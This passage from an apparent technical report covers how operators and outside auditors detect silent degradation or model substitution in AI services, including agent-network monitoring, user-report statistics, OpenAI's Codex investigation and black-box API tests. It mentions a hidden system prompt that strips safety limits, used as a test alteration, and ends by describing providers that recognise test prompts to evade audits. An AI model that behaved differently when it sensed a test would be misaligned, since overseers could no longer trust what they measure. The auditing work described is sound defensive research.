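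Rerouting is fast, but many faults need another remedy. In the 156 serious Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, rerouting was the effective measure in 4.5% of cases and restarting in 9%. Another 28% needed a change to code or configuration. In 48%, engineers only monitored the incident.

Some routers shift traffic gradually. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes one that chooses models based on cost and the quality of their past answers. In one test, a model's quality scores fell by about 18% while it kept responding and charging as usual. The router cut the model's share of requests from 71% to 50%. After the model recovered, its share rose only to 54%.

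Restoring traffic to a component is difficult because a component that gets no work provides no evidence of recovery. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in networks of AI agents that pass tasks to each other without a central manager. An agent in such a network can keep replying in the correct format while its work gets much worse.

In MeshHeal, neighbouring agents score each piece of work before anyone uses it. If the score is low or the reviewer's repeated scores disagree, two reviewers discuss the work and can replace it. Over a longer period, the system compares each agent's scores with those of healthy neighbours on the same type of task. It averages the agent's last eight shortfalls and calculates

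$$z = \frac{\text{agent's average shortfall} - \text{neighbours' median}}{\text{neighbours' normal spread}}$$

The spread is the distance from the neighbours' median to their 25th percentile, with a minimum of 0.10. If $z$ reaches 1.2, two reviewers check all of the agent's work. If $z$ reaches 2 twice in a row, the agent stops getting ordinary tasks. After every ten tasks in the network, it becomes eligible for one trial task, which reviewers check. If the results are good, the agent returns first to close supervision and then to normal work.

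In the main experiment, two of six agents switched from a large model to a very small one. MeshHeal solved 83.9% of tasks, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative, and used less than half as many tokens. In a separate recovery test, MeshHeal isolated the two agents after averages of 8 and 12 tasks, but took about 45 tasks to restore each agent after it recovered.

Comparing agents with their neighbours also worked better than two simpler detectors in tests with two pairs of models. With one pair, a fixed limit on scores wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, and CUSUM wrongly isolated two of them. With the other pair, CUSUM missed one of the two degraded agents. CUSUM can be combined with the neighbour comparison by using it to track the gap between an agent and its neighbours.

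MeshHeal's main experiment tested a fault far larger than a drop from 90% to 80%. In an audit, healthy agents averaged a review score of 0.89 and degraded agents averaged 0.08. MeshHeal also succeeded with a milder fault, but most agents stayed healthy in every experiment. If most of an agent's neighbours had the same fault as the agent, they would all look normal in the comparison.

### Privacy limits

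Fine slices can identify individual users. If the invented fleet's 100,000 users are spread evenly over 20 regions, 10 application versions and 4 plans, each slice has 125 users. Dividing each slice among 50 languages leaves an average of 2.5 users, so its success rate is close to a record of how one person's conversations went.

An operator can hide slices with fewer than 50 users, but then it can't see a fault that affects only 30 people. It could instead start with broad slices, allow finer ones only during an investigation, and record who looks at them.

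Scoring is more intrusive because a person or a model has to read the answers. An automatic scorer can save the score and attributes and discard the text, but then engineers can't check the scores for mistakes or see what went wrong. Limited access to conversations slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025.

Users can let engineers read their conversations, but those who agree may not be typical. If hospitals and law firms refuse, the scored sample provides little information about medical and legal work. For these customers, the operator has to rely on signals that don't require reading conversations (such as retries and tool errors), test prompts that resemble their work, and whatever they report.

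## Reports from users

Users see whole conversations about their own tasks, with their own settings and equipment, which most monitoring leaves out. However, they choose whether to complain, and many of their complaints are unrelated to any fault in the service. In October 2025, OpenAI had to work out what was causing a growing number of complaints about Codex while its own measures looked normal.

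### The Codex investigation

User complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched the GPT-5-Codex model. Staff had noticed nothing wrong in their own work, and the main product measures had not declined. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full time.

OpenAI's team began by improving the reports. A new version of Codex's /feedback command let users choose "bug", "good result", "bad result" or "other" and add a description. Engineers could then trace the conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. OpenAI released the new version the day after it announced the investigation and encouraged people to use it, so that the team would have enough reports to notice an unusual number from any one cluster or type of hardware. With new tools for looking up the details,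 engineers were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

The team also simplified the system. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers used. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a piece of software on or off for some of the traffic, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent flags allow $2^{60}$ combinations, about a billion billion, so nobody could test them all. Meanwhile, a small group spent the week suggesting possible causes and testing them one at a time.

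One of the team's methods used people's behaviour instead of their complaints. Engineers trained models to predict hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product. The models took into account the AI model, Codex version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and plan. If people on one type of hardware leave more often than similar people on other hardware, the hardware may be at fault. But those people may also differ in ways the data don't include, so the team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older hardware did slightly worse in the evaluations, and the retention data gave this some support.

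| Finding | What users could notice | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware did slightly worse | Slightly worse results | Removed the hardware |
| Quality fell with repeated compaction | Less accurate work in long sessions | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
| A sampling bug affected under 0.25% of sessions | Answers that changed language in mid-sentence | Prepared a fix |
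| Codex sometimes deleted and recreated a file after a failed edit | A missing file if something interrupted the work | Planned limits on risky edits and better training |
| Codex retried some tasks with longer and longer time limits | Long waits | Planned better training |

When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, compaction has the model write a summary and continue the session from that. After several compactions, Codex was working from summaries of summaries. The sampling bug was in software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, so that its output fits a required format. The bug left the model continuing from text unlike anything it normally processed, and one answer began in English and ended in Korean.

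The long waits are a clear case of differential observability. Users said tasks took longer, while OpenAI's monitoring showed that response times had improved. Both could be true, because a task with several retries can take a long time even if the model responds quickly at every step.

Many checks found nothing important. Engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens the model had received over several months. They found two extra newline characters, which didn't affect performance. They also found no decline when they evaluated every Codex version since 0.40, web search and two months of prompt changes.

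OpenAI attributed the complaints to smaller faults rather than a single large one, combined with changes in how people used Codex, such as more frequent compaction and more complicated sets of tools. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish the evaluation scores or estimate how much each cause contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether these causes account for the decline that users described.

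### A fault that the investigation missed

There was at least one other fault at the time. A version of Codex released on 1 October 2025 included a security measure that deleted certain settings before Codex ran other programs. Programs use those settings to find shared code, including fast mathematical routines. Without them, a program often kept working but used a much slower routine or ran on the computer's main processor instead of its GPU.

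In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch reports tracing a fault in OpenAI's Codex that made one calculation take 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The fault affected only people with certain scientific or custom software installations, and the settings looked correct in their own terminals. On 8 January 2026, johnzfitch sent OpenAI an explanation and a test that reproduced the fault. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, after the fault had lasted 100 days, and thanked johnzfitch in its release notes.

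OpenAI's October evaluations covered versions with this fault, but presumably ran on machines that didn't depend on the deleted settings. Tracing reports to server hardware couldn't have revealed the fault either, because the slowdown happened on the user's computer. The fault came too late to explain September's complaints, but it may have caused some of October's complaints about slow tasks. It was a large fault for the people it affected.

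### Counting reports by server group

Suppose that users of the invented fleet report 1% of bad answers. On a healthy day, the fleet gives 100,000 bad answers and receives 1,000 reports. When one group's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, there are 102,000 bad answers and 1,020 reports. If people report independently, a daily count has a standard deviation of about the square root of its average:

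| | Reports on a healthy day | Reports with the fault | Standard deviation on a healthy day | Size of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 1,020 | 31.6 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Faulty group | 20 | 40 | 4.5 | 4.5 standard deviations |

The extra 20 reports are indistinguishable from noise in the fleet's total but stand out in the group's own count. An alarm set at 36 reports would go off on fewer than one day in 1,000 in a healthy group and on about 76% of days in the faulty group. Scoring 100 answers from each group would detect the fault on only about 44% of days. If users reported only 0.1% of bad answers, the operator would need ten days to collect the same evidence.

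All of this depends on each report recording the server group that produced the bad answer. The software has to attach that group, which may not be the one handling the session when the user complains. A complaint on a public forum usually lacks this record, so it can only add to the total across all groups.

Many real reports don't concern a fault. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, analysed more than 50 million items of feedback, collected over a year, on six services of WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. The share that described a problem with the system ranged from 11% for the workplace service to 67% for the main messaging service. Other users asked how much money they could transfer in a day, suggested a yawning emoji or complained about a boss. The messaging service made users choose a category before writing, which may have discouraged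 irrelevant messages.

If 67% of the invented fleet's reports described real problems, each group would get 30 reports on a healthy day, and the fault's 20 extra reports would be 3.6 standard deviations above normal. If 11% did, each group would get about 180, and the same 20 reports would be only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. A filter can restore much of the signal. Jiang and colleagues trained one that sorted relevant from irrelevant items with about 90% accuracy. Feedback topics also changed little from one software version to the next, so a filter trained on old reports should keep working for a while.

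### Who is missing from each signal

A written report is only one way in which users reveal a problem. Each signal leaves out different people.

| Signal | Who is missing | What biases it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Most users, who never rate an answer | People may reward flattery or an answer the model should have refused |
| Written reports | People without the time or knowledge to describe the problem | The design of the form, and messages about other subjects |
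| Retries and corrections | People who accept a wrong answer or give up | People also rephrase when their own request was unclear |
| Abandonment | People who must use the service for work | Prices, holidays, rival products and finished tasks |
| Support tickets | People who have no access to support or expect no help | A blocked account is more likely to prompt a ticket than slightly worse answers |
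| Forum posts | People who don't use the forum, often less technical users | News, votes and what others have already posted |

Only 1% to 3% of users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, according to a figure quoted in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). If routing in the invented fleet is sticky by user, 20 to 60 of the faulty group's 2,000 users would give ratings. Those users may not be typical of the rest, and people can give good ratings to a harmful change, as OpenAI had already learned from GPT-4o's sycophantic update.

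Retries are far more common than ratings but harder to interpret. If users retry after 30% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, a healthy group would get 1,500 retries a day and the faulty group 2,000, an increase of about 13 standard deviations. But this calculation assumes that every group gets the same kind of work.

Dissatisfaction in a conversation is also hard to detect automatically. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled 109 conversations for praise, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained such feedback, and most of it was negative. An automatic detector using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model would probably do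 better, but some messages are ambiguous even to a person. A request to label a chart's axis may mean that the chart was bad, or that the user has just thought of an improvement.

Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model when it answered requests it should have refused, some of them to encourage it to go further. So a route with a broken safety filter might get better feedback than one whose filter works.

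### Faults that users cannot see

People can report only the problems they notice. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, sorted the risks that users described in Reddit discussions about seven chatbots into seven categories from a US government framework. On average, 61.3% of the reports about each chatbot concerned validity and reliability, which includes factual errors and inconsistent answers. Across all the reports, about 4% concerned privacy and 1% concerned whether people could understand how the system reached its answer. The researchers think people mostly report problems that are immediately apparent in daily use.

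These percentages measure how often people discuss each problem, not how often it occurs. The researchers collected top-ranked posts and their comments from 51 Reddit communities, leaving out comments of ten words or fewer. Happy users and people who don't use Reddit were unlikely to appear in the data. A language model assigned the categories, and its choices matched those of human reviewers in 87% of a test sample.

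Few users would notice security flaws in code, because a program with such a flaw can run perfectly well. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The figures for two older Claude models were 51% and 50%, so the change was tiny, although Nolan presents it as a sign that quality had fallen. The figures are better evidence of a long-standing weakness, since OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in only about 30% of tasks. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice developers would not catch the flaws in Claude's code.

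A fault that makes wrong answers more convincing could reduce complaints. Experts would still notice some of the errors, so an operator might compare reports from experienced programmers with those from beginners. If complaints rise only among the experienced programmers, the beginners may be getting equally bad code without knowing it.

### Rising expectations and harder tasks

Complaints can also increase when the model hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions.

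For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters did choose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start, so they had not become worse at telling the two answers apart.

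Part of the change happened within individuals. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

The increase may also have come from users asking harder questions. After the researchers adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversation, the increase was still 1.57 points a month, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts. But their data did not include the text of the prompts, so the adjustment could have missed some increase in difficulty. Codex users were making their setups more complicated in 2025, and people may well give a model harder work as they come to trust it.

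A drift this fast would be a serious problem for an operator that watches the overall level of dissatisfaction. If rising expectations increased the share of answers that users reject by 1.71 points a month, in under four days they would produce a change as large as the invented fleet's 0.2-point fall.

Comparing groups removes most of this drift, because users' expectations rise in every group. Chen, Zheng and Zhu made a similar correction. For each of the models with the most votes, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

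### News, forums and the number of complaints

Some people are always saying that a chatbot has got worse, so an operator can't treat every such complaint as evidence of a new fault. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of a large Reddit community, the share of posts describing a recent drop in quality was 3.9% in November 2023 and 5.0% in the latest period. The share expressing frustration with product updates rose much more, from 2.4% to 7.8%.

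Some users expected a decline before it happened. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who, when Claude Opus 4.1 came out, advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic "quietly make it worse in a few weeks". After the release, talk of declining performance increased by 6.8 percentage points, which the researchers linked to a bug that Anthropic had acknowledged. Another user insisted that the problem continued after Anthropic declared it fixed. This user may have been left with a bad impression from the earlier fault, but may also have been right, because Anthropic was still correcting related faults until 18 September 2025.

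News coverage can raise the number of complaints without any change in the service. Suppose a widely read article makes users of the invented fleet three times as likely to report a bad answer. A healthy group then gets 60 reports a day instead of 20, and an alarm set at 36 goes off in nearly every group. The faulty group gets 120, which is 3.9% of all reports, the same share as before the article. On a healthy day, each group's share is 2%. The extra reports make the comparison more precise, as long as the article affects all groups equally. If the article blames one application version, users of that version will probably complain more whether or not it has a fault.

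A company's response can discourage complaints too. Nolan writes that during the Claude Code problems of 2026, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One developer described being made to question the quality of their own work. Users in that position may stop reporting a real fault, and the fall in complaints would then look like a recovery.

The number of user reports does not reliably indicate how serious a problem is. Jiang and colleagues examined 509 problems in WeChat's services that engineers had linked to user feedback. More serious problems usually attracted more reports, but one in the second-highest of five severity levels received only 15, while one in the lowest level received 10,500. Angry wording was a useful sign of severity only in the games service, and message length was generally not a useful one.

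### How often people notice first

People still discover many faults that automatic monitoring misses, though the studies described earlier counted very different kinds of incident:

| Study | Incidents | Share that people noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft's generative AI services, June 2020 to February 2024 | 38.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft's other cloud services in the same period | 13.7% |
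| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 serious AI incidents at Microsoft, April to June 2025 | About 26% |
| Bajaj | 36 AI incidents in public records | 53% |
| Wu | 22 silent failures in one personal assistant | About 70% |

The two Microsoft figures for AI don't prove that monitoring improved between 2024 and 2025, because the later study left out less serious incidents. In Microsoft's records, "people" includes its own engineers as well as customers. In Wu's study, the person who noticed a problem was mostly the owner, who saw that a digest looked shallow or that a daily analysis had not arrived. Wu then spent half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and kept finding more problems this way than the automatic checks did.

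The studies can only count faults that someone noticed. Pandey and Singh point out that engineers mostly find and fix failures that produce errors, because monitoring is designed for those. The true share of faults that escape automatic monitoring is therefore probably higher than the share among known incidents.

Reports from people were also fairly reliable in Microsoft's AI services. Chen and colleagues found that 6.6% of the incidents people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors. The 6.6% covers only reports that became incident tickets, so it doesn't show what share of all customer complaints were correct. Reports from people were harder to handle, and engineers had to pass 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of those from monitors.

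The text of a complaint can contain information that an automatic scorer misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models trying to correct faulty answers resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they had the user's feedback. Yet when other models compared the results in pairs, they often preferred the version made without the feedback. An operator that relies on such a judge could therefore miss a fault that a user has correctly reported.

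One detailed complaint can be enough to start an investigation, as johnzfitch's was. Engineers can repeat the request on the same route and on a trusted one. To estimate how common the problem is, the operator can ask a random sample of users in every server group whether their last answer was good. Some users won't reply and others won't recognise a wrong answer, but the operator at least knows how many people it asked.

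## Testing a model service from outside

Customers, researchers and regulators can test an AI service without access to its operator's records. They see the text of each answer and how long it took to arrive. Some services also return metadata, such as the model name that ChatGPT subscribers found in their browsers' records. Some return log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested log probabilities from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter and received them from 164 (23%).

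Outsiders usually can't see which server group answered a prompt or choose which group receives it. Response times are a poor way to identify the group, because answers can also be slow when the service is busy.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Most outside tests compare two samples of answers to the same prompts. One sample comes from the current service, and the other comes from a reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date or a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. The auditor then estimates how likely a difference as large as the one observed would be if both samples came from the same system.

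Comparing a model's current outputs with its earlier ones can't reveal a fault that was already there. Comparing them with a trusted copy's outputs avoids this problem, but an auditor can run a copy only if the developer has published the model's weights. For a closed model, an auditor could compare two services that offer it. In August 2025, two of Anthropic's three bugs affected only TPU servers behind its own interface, so a comparison with Claude on Amazon Bedrock might have revealed them.

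Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem this two-sample form. Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both samples come from the same system, answers from different samples should match as often as answers within one sample. With $k_{PP}$ and $k_{QQ}$ as the average matches within each sample and $k_{PQ}$ as the average between them, the difference is

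$$D = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

If answers match at 20 of 50 positions within each sample but only 14 between samples, $D$ is 12. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compressed weights. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published.

### Tracking log probabilities

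Log probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token, so a test that uses them can be far cheaper. In Chauvin and colleagues' method, the auditor sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output. The service returns that token and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

Even a healthy service returns slightly different numbers each time, because of rounding and batching. The auditor therefore repeats the request in each of two periods and averages each token's log probability. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor uses the lowest value in that list, since the true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average size of the change over all $n$ tokens that appeared:

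$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages in the two periods. If three tokens' averages change by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.20, then $S$ is 0.14. To judge whether that is unusual, the auditor mixes the replies from both periods, divides them at random into two new groups, and recalculates $S$. The auditor repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an $S$ at least as large as the original.

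To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, with changes ranging from one step of extra training to removing all the weights. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5.

| Method | What it sends | Accuracy | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
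|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 prompt, for 1 token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 100 prompts, for 5 tokens each | 0.878 | $332 |
| The test by Gao and colleagues | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |

The cost advantage is clear, but the lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is within the margin of error. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour, but each test used ten answers per prompt, so a monitor running at that rate would need ten hours to collect enough data for one test.

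Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next 24, and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the probability of a typical listed token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule prevents most false alarms, but it probably missed many of the small changes the method can detect in the laboratory.

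The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. The endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in about 11 years of combined observation. Those of the other seven providers had 34 in about 32 years, roughly four times the rate. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

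The test can detect a change in the service, but it can't distinguish a fault from new chips, faster software or a better model. On one endpoint, the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a harmless change in how the software converts text to tokens. An auditor who finds a change still has to score some answers to learn whether the service got worse.

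The method can also miss some failures. A one-letter prompt can't reveal that a coding assistant has lost part of a long conversation. A bug in the final random draw might not show up either, because the model calculates its probabilities before that step.

Averages can also miss small partial faults. Suppose the auditor monitors the invented fleet and the router assigns each request at random. A sample of 24 replies has a 38% chance of including at least one from the faulty group. But a single unusual reply moves the averages by only 1/24 of its difference from the normal replies, so $S$ would almost never reach 1.0. The auditor would do better to check whether a few individual replies form a separate cluster.

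### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the output text and uses few tokens. It relies on "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break such a tie. If two tokens have equal scores and a change puts one of them ahead by 0.05, the softmax formula gives the leader a probability of

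$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.05/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, that is 51%, which an auditor could hardly distinguish from 50%. At a temperature of 0.01, it is 99.3%, so a prompt that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. In theory, exact ties for the most likely output should almost never happen, but rounding and batching make them common. Researchers who tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one border input on 73% of them.

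The auditor then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and later checks each input by collecting three new answers. If an input has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. It will do this on all five inputs only about 0.1% of the time.

The method had an accuracy of 0.9 on altered small models, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one, which may have given many users better answers.

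The researchers counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days afterward. This rule would have excluded the corrupted output from Claude's Opus models in August 2025, which lasted about three days. Border inputs are also sensitive to harmless rounding differences, so the answers could change when a router moves an auditor's requests from one kind of chip to another, even if both chips are healthy.

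### When only some answers change

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of detection depends on the share of altered answers. Their test requires a trusted local copy of the model. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and to the local copy 100 times. The auditor then uses the local copy to rank each token in every answer by how likely it was compared with the other possible tokens at that position. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

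For each prompt, the auditor calculates the share of local answers that scored lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, these 100 shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single answer that scores higher than 97 of the 100 local ones is weak evidence of a different model. But if 30 of the service's 100 answers score higher than 90% of the local ones, when about 10 should, the service is probably running a different model. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how uneven the spread is.

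The researchers replaced a share of the answers, from 0% to 100%, with answers from an altered model. They plotted the test's power against that share and reported the area under the curve. If a test never detected shares below some threshold and always detected shares above it, the area would be 1 minus the threshold. An area of 0.64 therefore corresponds very roughly to a threshold of 36%.

| Alteration | Area under the power curve | Rough threshold |
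|---|---|---|
| Weights stored as 4-bit numbers | 0.39 to 0.64, depending on the model | 36% to 61% |
| Weights stored as 8-bit numbers | 0.05 to 0.13 | No reliable detection |
| Hidden system prompt that removes safety limits | 0.86 to 0.90 | 10% to 14% |

Even the easiest of these alterations to detect would have to affect about 10% of answers before a test using 100 prompts would usually detect it. The fault in the invented fleet affects only 2% of requests.

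Detection is harder because honest services also differ from the trusted copy. They may use a different temperature, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. One service that Zhu and colleagues tested left out the space at the start of each answer, and the test based on matching positions classified it as different every time. After they restored the space, that test flagged it in only 21% of trials. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares which tools a model selects, because small changes to the prompt rarely alter the selection. It reports detecting all 630 substitutions, but each of these replaced one model completely with another.

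Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for honest differences and looks for a minority of unusual answers. For each token $t$ in an answer, the auditor's copy of the model calculates the surprisal $s_t$, which is minus the token's log probability. It also calculates the average surprisal $H_t$ and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ that its own tokens would have at that point. The answer's score is

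$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

A different temperature or an added penalty shifts the scores of nearly all the answers together. To remove most of this shift, the auditor picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. An answer from another model may still have a high score, so the auditor counts the answers whose score $z$ is above 3. To set the alarm, the auditor first runs the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chooses a limit for this count that each configuration rarely exceeds.

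The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised. The next table gives the chance of detection when a service advertised Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but answered some ordinary requests with another model.

| Model used for some answers | 5% of 200 answers | 10% of 200 | 25% of 200 | 10% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
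| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same older model from two hosts, so the host's settings matter a great deal. In a separate comparison on short answers, Mei and colleagues found that the rank-based test and the position-matching test had no power to detect a 10% substitution once they had to allow for legitimate differences. The researchers adapted these rival tests themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

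This test would also usually miss a 2% fault. Such a fault would affect an average of 4 answers in 200, and for the requests in the table the alarm goes off only when 6 or more answers are unusual. Sending more requests would help if the faulty answers were unusual enough, as answers with stray Thai words might be.

An auditor can also estimate how many requests are affected. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers, because each model has its own habits in choosing them. Suppose a certain kind of answer makes up a share $a$ of the advertised model's replies and $q$ of the substitute's. If it makes up a share $f$ of the service's replies, the estimated share of requests that went to the substitute is

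$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

With $a$ at 2%, $q$ at 80% and $f$ at 10%, the estimate is about 10%. An auditor who doesn't know which model is the substitute can set $q$ to 100% to get a minimum, which is about 8% here.

When the two models were clearly different, the researchers needed about 64 requests to detect substitution in 5% of answers, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. Each of these samples contains about three substituted answers on average. By the same rule, detecting a 2% share would take about 160 requests. Closely related models are much harder to tell apart, and halving the share can then quadruple the number of requests needed. A server group with a mild fault still runs the right model, so the fault is probably similarly hard to detect.

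### One account may see only one server group

These estimates assume that each request has the same independent chance of reaching the altered model. Sticky routing breaks that assumption for outside auditors, as it does for an operator's test accounts, so the number of accounts matters more than the number of prompts.

If the invented fleet's routing is sticky by user and the auditor has $n$ independently assigned accounts, the chance that at least one account is in the faulty group is $1-0.98^n$.

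| Accounts | Chance that at least one is in the faulty group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 149 | 95% |
| 228 | 99% |

After reaching the faulty group, an auditor still has to identify which accounts are in it. Suppose the auditor sends 200 scored prompts from each of 149 accounts, or 29,800 in all, and compares each account's scores with those of a trusted reference. About three accounts will be in the faulty group, and the test should flag two or three of them. It will also flag about four healthy accounts by chance, so the auditor has to retest every flagged account with new prompts.

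Log-probability tracking would make this much cheaper on services that support it. Hourly requests would cost about $0.14 a year per account, or about $21 for 149 accounts, not counting subscriptions. The auditor could then compare the accounts with each other on the same day, which would reveal even a fault present from the start. If the fleet uses several kinds of chip, healthy accounts would fall into several groups, and the auditor would have to score answers from each group to find out which is worse.

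The accounts also have to be independent. If one office creates all 149, the router may send their requests to the same region. Volunteers in different places would give better coverage, and their accounts would have the varied plans and histories of ordinary customers.

Some services route requests partly by the opening of the prompt, as OpenAI does for prompt caching. A monitor that sends such a service the same prompt every hour could keep reaching the same few machines. An auditor might reach more of them by varying the opening than by adding accounts.

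### Public trackers of coding agents

One-token tests can't show whether a coding assistant still completes its tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50 tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro coding benchmark. It runs them directly in Claude Code, so it also tests the product layer. The site publishes its threshold for a statistically significant change in success rate at each sample size. The last two columns below are calculated from those thresholds, assuming that Claude Code normally completes half the tasks and that this rate is known exactly.

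| Tasks | Change needed | Chance of noticing a 3-point fall | Chance of noticing a 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 6% | 29% |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | 25% | 98% |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 70% | Nearly 100% |

A tracker of this size can detect a large decline within a week, but it can detect a small one only if the decline lasts about a month. Anthropic's limits on answer length lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% and were in place for four days, so the tracker would probably have missed them. If it starts a new session for each task, it would also have missed the bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

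Cost keeps the samples small, since a coding task can take many model calls. An earlier public tracker, DailyBench, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A flat line on the tracker's graph is good evidence that the whole service hasn't declined sharply, but under sticky routing, a user whose requests go to a bad server group can learn very little from it.

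### Providers that recognise a test

A provider that wanted to hide a change could look for test prompts and answer them with the advertised model. A test that sends the letter "x" every hour and requests one token is easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues therefore use prompts from real conversations and send each one only once.

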